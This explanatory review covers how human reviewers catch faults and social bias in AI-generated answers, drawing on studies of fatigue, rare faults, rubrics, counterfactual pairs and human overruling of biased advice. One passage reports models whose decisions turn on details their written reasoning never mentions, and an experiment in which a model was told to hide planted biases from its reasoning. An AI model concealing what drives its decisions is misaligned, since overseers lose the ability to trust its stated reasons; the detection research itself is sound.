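Direct evidence of fatigue in text labelling is limited. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement (Randolph's kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. But the work took more than two months, and the later batches coincided with coursework deadlines, so the fall isn't evidence that the students tired within a session.

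Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for "autopilot", meaning long runs of the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. A random order would give about 1.6 with the dataset's final mix of labels, so this is weak evidence that the students had stopped thinking. Their agreement was 0.98 when they labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, compared with 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Tiredness doesn't obviously explain that gap, and students who worked at the same time may have talked to each other.

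Teachers' marking provides far more data. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that work marked later in a sequence received lower scores and harsher comments, and that students challenged those marks more often. The software listed students by surname, which put those late in the alphabet at a disadvantage. When teachers worked from Z to A, the disadvantage reversed. The gap between early and late surnames was small, at 0.6 points out of 100 according to FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students*. Fatigue is one possible cause, and the extra complaints may partly reflect the lower scores. These markers became harsher, although people usually worry that a tired reviewer will let everything through.

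Scores can also change with position when nobody is tired. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 people each rated only five items. Weak items got higher scores near the beginning than near the end, while the best item got somewhat lower scores near the beginning, probably because people rate cautiously until they have seen the range of items. Working faster isn't proof of fatigue either. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that the time people take per tweet drops over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session.

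The best experiment on catching faults comes from code review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review five short files, two of which contained a planted error. For one error, the odds of detection were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. A developer with a 60% chance of finding it in the first file would have about a 35% chance in the last. Position made no difference to detection of the other error. Developers also spent different amounts of time viewing the first and last files, so haste may explain some of the effect.

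### Minutes per answer

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking with a formula from search theory:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here s(V) is the chance of finding a fault within V minutes if there is one, and κ is the average time needed to find it. Reviewers who catch 60% of faults in three minutes have a κ of about 3.3 minutes. By this formula, they would catch 37% in 90 seconds and 84% in six minutes.

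The formula assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually find the fault, which isn't true of a reviewer who doesn't know the correct dose. It also doesn't fit the tweet study well, where the students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9 with no matching fall in agreement. But agreement doesn't measure the share of errors caught, and judging the mood of a tweet takes much less searching than checking a letter against a patient's record.

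Lijo tested the model only on an AI reviewer, which checked figures in short company briefs. When given an error rate one-tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but it illustrates how the causes can overlap, since a reviewer who expects few faults may also spend less time looking for them.

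### When faults are rare

Nearly all the measurements of how rarity affects detection come from tasks using images. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of cases as when they appeared in 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Trained professionals showed the effect too. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

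The effect of rarity on people who review text is less clear. The shift toward missing rare cases was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, and reviewers of generated answers seldom learn this. In some categorising tasks without such feedback, people instead widen the category as clear examples become rare, and flag milder ones. A reviewer looking for condescending replies might therefore miss more of them or start to object to harmless wording.

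Knowing that faults are rare may be enough to make reviewers miss them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. The students got no feedback during the main task, but they knew what share of the cells were cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Reviewers who know that their system is right 98% of the time are in a somewhat similar position.

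### Workload in practice

Organisations can add to the burden by generating drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at a large New York health system. The system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Staff used 19.4% of drafts overall, with some improvement after changes to the prompts. Drafts cut message turnaround by 6.76% but slightly increased the number of steps. Turnaround includes waiting, so the reduction doesn't show that staff spent less time working.

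Other hospitals have found that drafts save little or no working time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a US study in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. In another study, reading and writing times didn't change, but staff reported less exhaustion.

The Dartmouth College study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* estimates that the best systems would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%, compared with 24% if the draft were another clinician's reply. Much of the editing may therefore come from differences between clinicians, which a more accurate model would not remove. An LLM judge made these estimates by comparing drafts with clinicians' own replies. Nobody timed the edits, and a busy clinician might accept a draft that she would have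 written differently.

Some drafts also need more thought than the amount of editing suggests. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with persistent nausea who was taking medicine for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet. Her physician asked whether she might be pregnant, a question that takes seconds to type but that a reviewer has to think of first.

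Checking takes much less time for someone who already knows the answer. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes the newspaper VG, where AI suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before journalists see them, and in October it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. At the regional paper Bergens Tidende, reporters check AI summaries of their own stories. An editor there estimates that this takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, while writing a summary by hand takes three to five. An editor's check adds a minute or two. These estimates come from organisations that help fund Trattner's research centre, but it is plausible that reporters can check quickly because they know what their stories say. An adviser checking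 an unfamiliar answer must first find out what is correct.

### Shorter sessions and rotation

Shorter sessions and rotation between tasks should help if tiredness is the cause, but they won't give reviewers more time per answer or make faults less rare. None of the studies of text or code described here tested breaks. Very short sessions also have a drawback if reviewers need their first couple of dozen items to settle in.

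Pei and colleagues suggest limiting each marker's load and randomising the order of work. Random order doesn't prevent late errors, but it stops them from always affecting the same people and makes fatigue easier to measure. For code review, Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first. A service could likewise show reviewers its riskiest answers first.

### Reading fewer answers

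Risk-based sampling gives reviewers more time per answer and a higher share of faulty answers. Suppose a screening tool selects 300 of the 1,000 answers, and these contain 16 of the 20 faults. Reading them for six minutes each takes 30 hours, and by Lijo's formula reviewers catch about 13 faults. Reading all 1,000 for three minutes each takes 50 hours and catches 12, so sampling does slightly better even though four faulty answers go out unread. If the tool found only ten of the faults, reviewers would catch about eight. It has to find at least 15 for sampling to catch more faults than reading everything.

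Answers not selected for review still need some checking. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food-benefit payments. When AI detection was weak, 17 jurisdictions met their error target when they reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did when they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI detected every error of the kinds it could recognise, the numbers were 21 and 27, but it still missed other kinds. Similarly, a tool built to find factual errors might leave every condescending reply unreviewed.

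Checking a random sample of the unreviewed answers can show whether it is safe to leave the rest unread. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of them are faulty, an organisation would need to check about 300 and find no faults, without missing any.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults and work independently, they both miss 16% of faults (0.4 × 0.4). Together they catch 84%, or about 17 of the 20 daily faults, compared with 12 for one reviewer. If the service acts on a flag from either reviewer, the number of sound answers flagged rises from 49 to about 96. The second reading takes another 50 hours, or more than ten hours for each additional fault caught.

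When reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the chance that both miss one is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the pair catches 72% of faults. If r = 1, the pair catches only 60%, the same as one reviewer alone, so the second adds cost without any benefit. Even if they miss different faults, Lijo's formula predicts that one reviewer with six minutes would do as well as two with three minutes each. The case for a second reviewer is therefore strongest when she is likely to notice different things from the first.

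In a text-screening task without AI drafts, a second reader caught most of what a single reader missed. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, randomly assigned 280 people to screen research abstracts on one of two topics. Single screeners caught 86.6% of the relevant studies and pairs caught 97.5%, close to the 98.2% expected if their misses were independent. Pairs also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 31.3% compared with 20.8% for single screeners. Reviewers who read the same persuasive AI draft may share more of their misses than these screeners did.

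The catch rate also depends on how reviewers' judgements are combined. If one reviewer's flag is enough to stop an answer, adding a reviewer cannot lower the catch rate unless the reviewers become less careful, but a majority vote can lower it. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of rare faults, at least one of them flags 78% of the faults, but a majority flags only 35%. Epping and colleagues found with the cell images that when only 10% of cells were cancerous, majority votes of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did alone.

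## Which biases a reviewer can see, and how often reviewers report them

More time and a second reader help only if the answer under review contains the fault. Some social bias is visible in a single answer. Other social bias is visible only when a reviewer compares the answers to a counterfactual pair of questions, or only when somebody counts across hundreds of answers.

### Bias in one answer or one pair

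A reviewer who reads the question and the answer can see a stereotype or an unchallenged false premise, if they know enough to object to it. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether doctors should refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to specialists, "considering pain is a natural process with aging". GPT-4o correctly recommended a referral, so a reviewer who checked only the recommendation would have passed the answer. But GPT-4o also agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing, and all three physicians who reviewed the answer flagged it for accepting the premise.

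Other biased answers look harmless until the reviewer compares them with answers about a different patient. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, gave four models clinical questions and patient notes, most in two versions, one of which mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. In one note, a transgender woman had insomnia and signs of histrionic personality disorder. Claude 3 Haiku listed borderline personality disorder first among the possible diagnoses. The reviewer thought that diagnosis was reasonable to consider, but marked the answer as biased because the answer about a man with no stated transgender identity didn't include it.

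Reviewers generally found bias in more of the answers to prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, but a count of inappropriate answers would not have revealed this kind of bias. Depending on the model, they judged 43% to 62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned such an identity and 47% to 65% when it didn't, most often because of inaccuracy.

A reviewer who compares two answers has to decide whether they ought to differ. Akhras and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, first for a white patient and then for a Hispanic one. Both answers recommended opioids, but the answer for the white patient also covered doses and side effects, while the one for the Hispanic patient advised the doctor to consider cultural factors and address fears of addiction. All three physician reviewers said that the answers should have been the same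 and flagged the pair for stereotyping. In other pairs the answers should differ, for example because the most likely cause of a fever can depend on the country.

The two answers may also differ by chance, because a model can word its reply differently each time. Akhras and colleagues generated every answer three more times and found that the meaning stayed nearly the same while the wording varied moderately. A small difference in wording between the answers about two patients is therefore weak evidence of bias. The evidence is stronger if the difference is larger than the usual difference between repeated answers about the same patient.

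### Bias that exists only as a difference in rates

Suppose a health service's chatbot answers questions about painkillers, and some answers add a warning about addiction. The warning appears in 12% of answers about Black patients and 8% of answers about white patients. The questions are otherwise alike, and every answer is medically acceptable with or without the warning. Reviewers who judge the answers one at a time cannot discover the difference, for the following reasons:

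1. The reviewer sees one question and one answer, and passes the answer if it is acceptable.
2. An answer to one of these questions is acceptable whether or not it contains the warning.
3. A reviewer who makes no mistakes therefore passes every answer.
4. She would also pass every answer from a chatbot that warned both groups 10% of the time.
5. Since the two chatbots get identical verdicts, nobody can tell from the verdicts which one treats the groups differently.

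Better training or a larger panel would not help, because the argument holds even for a perfect reviewer. The argument would fail if the second premise were false. For example, a rubric could require the warning for certain drugs and forbid it for others, and a reviewer could then see each departure as an error. Reviewers could also change the first premise by recording whether each answer contains the warning, as well as whether it is acceptable. Somebody else could then compare the totals.

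An attentive reviewer might notice the pattern without a formal count, but her impression would be unreliable. If she read 100 answers about each group, she would see on average 12 warnings for Black patients and 8 for white patients, but there is about a 20% chance that she would see at least as many for white patients as for Black patients.

The number of answers needed per group is approximately:

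n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 12% and 8%, n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0736) / 0.0016, or about 880 answers per group. With rates of 11% and 9%, n would be about 3,500.

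Counterfactual pairs can reduce this number. If the chatbot gave a warning about the Black patient in every pair where it gave one about the white patient, and in another 4% of pairs, about 190 pairs would be enough. If the two answers in a pair were no more alike than answers to unrelated patients, the service would still need about 880 pairs. Pairs also keep the question the same for both groups, whereas in ordinary traffic two groups may get different answers because they asked different things.

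Reviewers can miss this kind of bias even when the errors are obvious. *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 4,806 items made from US medical licensing questions, with altered descriptions of the patients. Even the least biased model, GPT-4.1, was over 10 percentage points more accurate on questions about privileged groups than on those about unprivileged groups. A physician marking these answers could find every wrong one, treat each as an ordinary medical mistake, and not learn that mistakes were more common for some groups of patients unless she sorted her results by group.

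### Six dimensions of bias and three rubrics

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct test of whether reviewers report bias. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, collected 17,099 human ratings of medical answers, mainly from Med-PaLM 2, with its predecessor Med-PaLM as a comparison. Both models are now old, so the study is more useful as evidence about reviewers than about current systems.

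The researchers developed rubrics covering six dimensions of bias, drawing on a panel of equity experts, physicians' comments and a review of Med-PaLM 2's failures. The examples below are modeled on theirs.

| Dimension | Example | What a reviewer needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | An answer about joint health says that young people are not at risk | The answer, and knowledge of the exceptions |
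| Not inclusive | An answer about incontinence covers only women who have given birth | The answer, and an idea of who is missing |
| Stereotyping | An answer about an unmedicated birth uses a stereotyped term for the woman's group | The answer |
| Leaves out structural causes | An answer about cancer deaths mentions late diagnosis but not poor access to care | The answer, and knowledge of the causes |
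| Accepts a biased premise | An answer about heart disease repeats a derogatory stereotype from the question | The question and the answer |
| Could withhold help from some groups | An answer about malaria gives one group poorer information than another | Usually the answers for both groups |

Reviewers used three rubrics. With the first, they judged whether a single answer contained bias and, if so, whether it was minor or significant. With the second, they judged which of two answers to the same question was more biased. With the third, they read the answers to a counterfactual pair and judged whether the ideal answers would differ, how the actual answers differed, and whether the two together indicated bias. None of the rubrics covered differences in rates across many answers.

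Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the public (the "consumers") took part. The equity experts had backgrounds in fields such as epidemiology, social work and public health, and five of the nine also had medical training. The physicians and equity experts typically spent just over a minute on each item. At that rate, one person would need about 32 hours to record the warnings in the two groups of 880 answers each.

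The wording of the rubric considerably affected how often reviewers reported bias. In earlier work on the same models, physicians answered a single question about whether an answer contained information that was inapplicable or inaccurate for a particular demographic group. Pfohl and colleagues used a longer definition that also covers stereotypes and omissions, and got substantially higher rates of reported bias. A low rate from a narrow question may mean only that the rubric didn't cover most kinds of bias.

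### How often each group reported bias

All three groups rated answers to a set of 240 questions. The set contained 140 ordinary medical questions and 100 adversarial ones, which the researchers had written to provoke biased answers. The supplementary tables of the preprint, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), give most of the figures below. The last row follows from the rates and the alpha values.

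| | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that reported bias | 7.8% | 22.0% | 42.9% |
| Answers that a majority flagged | 1.7% | 8.0% | 21.0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a second reviewer confirms a flag | 16% | 31% | 44% |

The equity experts reported bias almost three times as often as the physicians, but the gap didn't hold across the study, so it doesn't show that equity experts are better at finding bias. Physicians reported bias in 14.1% of answers on the adversarial sets as a whole, and equity experts in 12.6%. Physicians also reported more bias than equity experts in answers to a larger set of 1,061 ordinary health questions, where the equity experts' rate was 3.0%.

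The gap on the mixed set may be due to its particular questions. If the equity experts flagged answers to its ordinary questions at the same 3% rate, they must have flagged nearly half of the answers to its 100 adversarial questions. These came from a collection with many openly offensive or misinformed premises, and equity experts may react more strongly than physicians to an answer that doesn't challenge such a premise. But there were only 11 physicians and nine equity experts, so a few people's habits could also explain much of the gap.

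Reviewers within each group also often flagged different answers as biased. When one physician flagged an answer, a second physician flagged it only 16% of the time. This is about twice the rate for a randomly chosen answer, so physicians agreed somewhat, but not much. When one consumer flagged an answer, a second consumer flagged it 44% of the time, barely above consumers' overall rate of 43%, so one consumer's flag was almost no help in predicting another's.

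Consumers' reports of bias varied more with age than with anything else the researchers measured. Those aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% among those aged 65 and over. Black participants reported it more often than white participants (59% compared with 37%), even after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. The researchers assigned answers at random, so it is unlikely that younger or Black participants reported more bias because they received worse answers. A consumer panel with a different age mix would have reported a different rate of bias for the same model.

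### The effect of the voting rule

Under a majority rule, an answer counts as biased only if at least two of three reviewers flag it. This reduced the physicians' rate from 7.8% of ratings to 1.7% of answers (four of 238). The published agreement figures imply that an any-vote rule, which requires only one flag, would have marked about a fifth of the answers as biased when physicians reviewed them and about half when equity experts did.

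An organisation could therefore report a bias rate of 2% or 20% from the same physicians' ratings of the same answers. The two rates differ so much because the physicians rarely flagged the same answer. If they had agreed perfectly, both rules would have given 7.8%.

An any-vote rule suits a search for problems, since someone can look again at each flagged answer, but it also counts every idiosyncratic objection. Larger panels also flag more answers under this rule, so rates from panels of three and five are not comparable. A majority rule gives fewer false alarms if flags are often mistaken, but it discards any bias that only a minority of reviewers can recognise. This is a serious drawback when the answers concern a group that few reviewers belong to.

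### Comparing two answers

When reviewers compared the models' answers, they usually saw no difference in bias. On the ordinary health questions, equity experts thought Med-PaLM 2's answer less biased than Med-PaLM's in 19.3% of cases and more biased in 2.0%. For physicians, the figures were 2.9% and 1.1%. The equity experts were much more willing to express a preference, even though they had seldom reported bias in these answers. A comparison may reveal small differences, such as whether an answer mentions people in different circumstances, that don't seem serious enough to flag on their own.

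Both groups also tended to judge Med-PaLM 2's answers less biased than physicians' answers. This could be a real advantage or an effect of length, since a longer answer has more room to mention different groups of people. In the experiment by Bologna and colleagues, the doctors wrote shorter answers than the models did.

Reviewers did not agree more when they rated counterfactual pairs. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings of 102 pairs, and equity experts in 18.3%. Alpha was −0.11 for the physicians (worse than chance) and 0.11 for the equity experts. This was partly because reviewers disagreed about whether the ideal answers should differ. On that question, alpha was 0.28 for physicians and −0.07 for equity experts. Reviewers who disagree about whether two patients need the same advice can read the same pair of answers with equal care and reach opposite verdicts.

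### A check against known misconceptions

Pfohl and colleagues also tested whether their procedure would catch bias that doctors had already documented. They used nine questions that Omiye and colleagues had written about race-based medical misconceptions, and had five physicians and five equity experts rate each answer.

Med-PaLM 2 answered several of the questions well. For instance, all five equity experts found no bias in its answer rejecting a genetic basis for race. But another answer repeated the false claim that Black skin is thicker than white skin, and only one of the five physicians and one of the five equity experts flagged it. When the equity experts compared this answer with Med-PaLM's correct answer that skin thickness is unrelated to colour, two of the five judged the false answer less biased and only one judged the correct answer less biased.

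Most reviewers also passed answers that recommended race-adjusted kidney calculators, which estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The version that Med-PaLM 2 gave multiplies the result by 1.21 if the patient is Black. Newer, recommended calculators leave race out. No answer to any of the nine questions got more than three flags from the five reviewers in a group.

Both faults were visible in a single answer, so the need for pairs or large samples can't explain why reviewers missed them. The reviewers more likely lacked the relevant knowledge, as did the unaided raters who answered Shi and colleagues' bias and fairness questions. A physician who learned the older kidney equation might see nothing wrong with it. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that fatigue or the breadth of the rubric may have contributed.

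A majority rule would make such misses more common, as it does for any fault that most reviewers overlook. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of flagging the skin answer, a majority of three will flag it only about 10% of the time. The 20% is a very rough estimate, based on two flags from ten reviewers, but the calculation suggests that the physicians' majority rate of 1.7% could understate real bias considerably.

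### What the ratings cannot settle

Nobody established in advance which answers were biased, so apart from hints from the nine questions, the study can't measure how often reviewers caught biased answers or wrongly flagged sound ones. On the mixed set, the equity experts may have found bias that the physicians missed, or they may have flagged more answers that were sound. Likewise, the consumers may have noticed problems from experience or objected to correct medical statements.

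The ratings also don't show how often Med-PaLM 2 was biased. If the true rate on the mixed set was 10%, physicians who caught 40% of the biased answers and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others would report 7.8%. If the true rate was 4%, the same catch rate and a false-alarm rate of about 6% could produce the same figure. A lower rate for one model than another is more informative, but only if the same reviewers judge both models' answers to the same questions.

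It is also unclear how much of what reviewers reported was bias. The rubrics asked only about bias, so a reviewer who disliked a vague or inaccurate answer could only record the complaint as bias. Some groups may have done this more readily than others. An organisation could reduce the problem by asking about accuracy and completeness separately, and by keeping a set of answers that specialists have already agreed on, including some without bias.

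### The same rubrics in palliative care

Akhras and colleagues used two of these rubrics in their study of end-of-life care. Three palliative care physicians, two from Montreal and one from London, attended a session to standardise their grading. They then independently judged GPT-4o's answers to 100 deliberately provocative questions and 84 counterfactual pairs that varied the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis.

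The physicians reported bias in 33% of ratings of the single answers, and 55% of the answers were flagged by at least one physician. For the pairs, they reported bias in 26% of ratings, with 15% of pairs flagged by a majority and 57% by at least one physician. The share flagged by at least one physician was again several times the share flagged by a majority, and agreement was again poor, even though the reviewers shared a specialty and had attended the standardisation session.

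In 67 of the 84 pairs, all three reviewers said that the ideal answers should not differ. They seem to have agreed on this more often than the reviewers in the Google study did. The questions made agreement easier, since a dying patient's need for pain relief doesn't depend on ethnicity. The three disagreed mostly about whether the differences they saw amounted to bias.

The study appeared in June 2026 but used answers from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues also used models from May 2024, so the bias rates in both studies may be well out of date. The reviewers' difficulties depend less on the model, although newer systems may write subtler answers that are harder to judge.

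### Perceived political slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political slant in models by how users perceive it, whereas most earlier audits relied on automated tests. Americans compared answers from different models without knowing which model had written each one. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford GSB reports that users perceived nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

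The most persuasive part of this result is that members of both parties, on average, saw a slant to the left. If only Republicans had seen one, it could have reflected their own position as easily as the models'. The companies' reputations can't explain the result either, because the answers were anonymous. But two people may still often disagree about a particular answer, because with thousands of judgements from each party, a small shared tendency can produce a clear average.

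Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they assess how users perceive the default slant of models, whatever the companies' motives. Perceived slant doesn't prove that an answer is unfair, but it is a sensible thing to measure for questions about values, where no expert can supply a correct answer. The researchers also found that instructing models to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so the measure responds to changes that an organisation can make.

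This research covers more recent models than the medical studies. Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture* describes an assessment of the major models released by late summer 2025. Newer models have since replaced those too, and companies can change a model's political behaviour between versions, so the ranking of companies may no longer hold.

LLM judges may be unreliable at detecting political slant. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models that classified news articles frequently labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A judge that made similar errors could report a slant in a neutral answer and miss one in an extreme answer. An organisation that used an LLM judge to save money would therefore need to check its results against the judgements of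 people from both sides of politics.

### Automated counterfactual testing

Software can compare far more pairs than a human panel. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. Their method looks for details that change a model's decisions without appearing as a reason in its written reasoning. It works in these steps:

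1. An LLM reads 30 sample applications and suggests details that might influence the decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing.
2. For each detail, an LLM writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides both versions.
4. A statistical test counts the pairs in which the decision changed. If the detail has no effect, about half of the changes should go each way.
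5. Another LLM checks whether the model cited the detail as a reason. If it did so in more than 30% of the changed pairs, the method drops the detail.

The researchers tested each detail on up to 2,500 applications, stopping early if the result was clear or unlikely to become clear. They set a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of details tested. Without this correction, testing 20 details that have no effect at the 5% level would produce one false finding on average.

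Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Every gender bias the method detected favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. The method also detected effects the researchers had not specified in advance, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in one model's hiring decisions and for formal writing in two models' loan decisions.

One loan example shows why a reviewer would struggle to find such a bias. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and either could satisfy a loan officer who saw it alone.

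Even this pair would not have established a bias. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The published significance level implies that the decision changed in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. A reviewer who saw only one changed pair would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing one that went against the minority religion, the opposite of the overall effect.

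Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their method with planted biases, which none of the human studies described here did. They instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and told it either to hide this in its reasoning or to state it. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), got the direction right each time, and correctly dropped all 40 stated ones. However, a bias that comes from a model's instructions may be stronger and easier to detect than one the model learned in training.

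The last step of the method needs care if an organisation wants to find all bias, not only unstated bias. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had few unstated biases, partly because it often commented on applicants' demographics in its reasoning. A model that openly counts ethnicity in an applicant's favour still treats applicants differently. Reporting stated and unstated effects side by side would be better for an ordinary fairness audit.

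The two versions of an application must also match in every other way that matters. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested details because their versions introduced other differences, and it may have missed some flawed versions. In the loan example, an applicant called Miguel Garcia had a Hindu affiliation, an unusual combination that might itself have affected the decision.

The test also can't decide what is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of a detail, and they treat each finding as a candidate for further audit. Spanish fluency might be irrelevant to one job and valuable in another, so someone who knows the work needs to judge whether its effect is unfair. The three tasks all end in a yes or no. The researchers think the approach could extend to open-ended answers if there is something to measure, such as whether a warning appears, but it is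 harder to see how it would find a condescending tone that nobody had defined.

The method can test only the details that a person or an LLM suggests. An LLM's suggestions may leave out a local prejudice, just as a panel's planted errors leave out faults that the panel can't recognise, but people can add suggestions of their own. For example, a reviewer who notices one oddly worded answer about an older patient can't tell from that answer whether the system treats older patients differently. The organisation can test her suspicion with several hundred pairs that differ only in the patient's age.

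## Whether people overrule biased recommendations

A reviewer can know that a system is biased and still accept what it recommends. To correct a biased recommendation, a person has to notice the bias, judge it wrong and overrule the recommendation. Two large experiments in simulated hiring and lending suggest that people don't reliably do all three.

### Noticing, judging and overruling

Suppose an employer's AI system grades applicants for a warehouse manager job and gives lower grades to anyone who has been out of work for a year or more. Many of the applicants this affects are women who stopped work to look after children. One recruiter sees a low grade with the explanation "less recent experience" and accepts it without noticing any bias, because the explanation is true. Another notices that mothers keep getting low grades, but doesn't consider the grades wrong because he thinks recent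 experience matters in this job. A third thinks the grades are unfair, but leaves them alone because she would have to justify every change to a manager who wants the shortlist by noon.

The employer's records show three accepted recommendations, but each recruiter needs different help. The first needs to see how grades differ between groups, the second needs a rule about career breaks, and the third needs time and her manager's support.

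Because each step depends on the one before, moderate failure rates at each step can leave most biased recommendations uncorrected. If recruiters notice 60% of biased recommendations, judge 70% of those to be wrong and overrule 80% of the ones they judge wrong, they correct only 34% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). Giving them complete freedom to overrule would raise this to 42%.

Overruling can also make decisions less fair, for example if a recruiter rejects a sound recommendation because he prefers male managers. A useful experiment therefore has to compare how often people overrule biased advice with how often they overrule fair advice, because someone who rejects half of each offers no particular protection against bias.

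### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, made this comparison with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points, turned it into 300 and chose how much to repay.

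The researchers used these results to train models that predicted which applicants would do well. The discriminatory models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" models used neither, but this does not guarantee fairness, since other details such as income can still differ between groups.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if the chosen applicants did well. About a third had no advice, a third had advice from a fair AI and a third had advice from a discriminatory AI. The AI graded each applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

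The professionals were "just as likely" to follow discriminatory advice as fair advice, according to the EU Policy Lab's news summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). The final report shows that even when the AI's preference was strongest, they chose the applicant it favoured only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They rejected a lot of advice, but were no more likely to reject it when they knew the AI discriminated. In an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), the researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

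The bankers would have earned more if they had always followed the advice. The applicants they chose repaid an average of about 109 points without advice, 107 with fair advice and 110 with discriminatory advice. Following every recommendation would have earned them 115 points with the fair AI and 120 with the discriminatory one. These figures may overstate how well the models performed, because the models were recommending the same people whose results they had been trained on. But the figures also mean that bankers who cared only about their earnings had no reason to reject discriminatory advice.

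### Effects on gender and nationality

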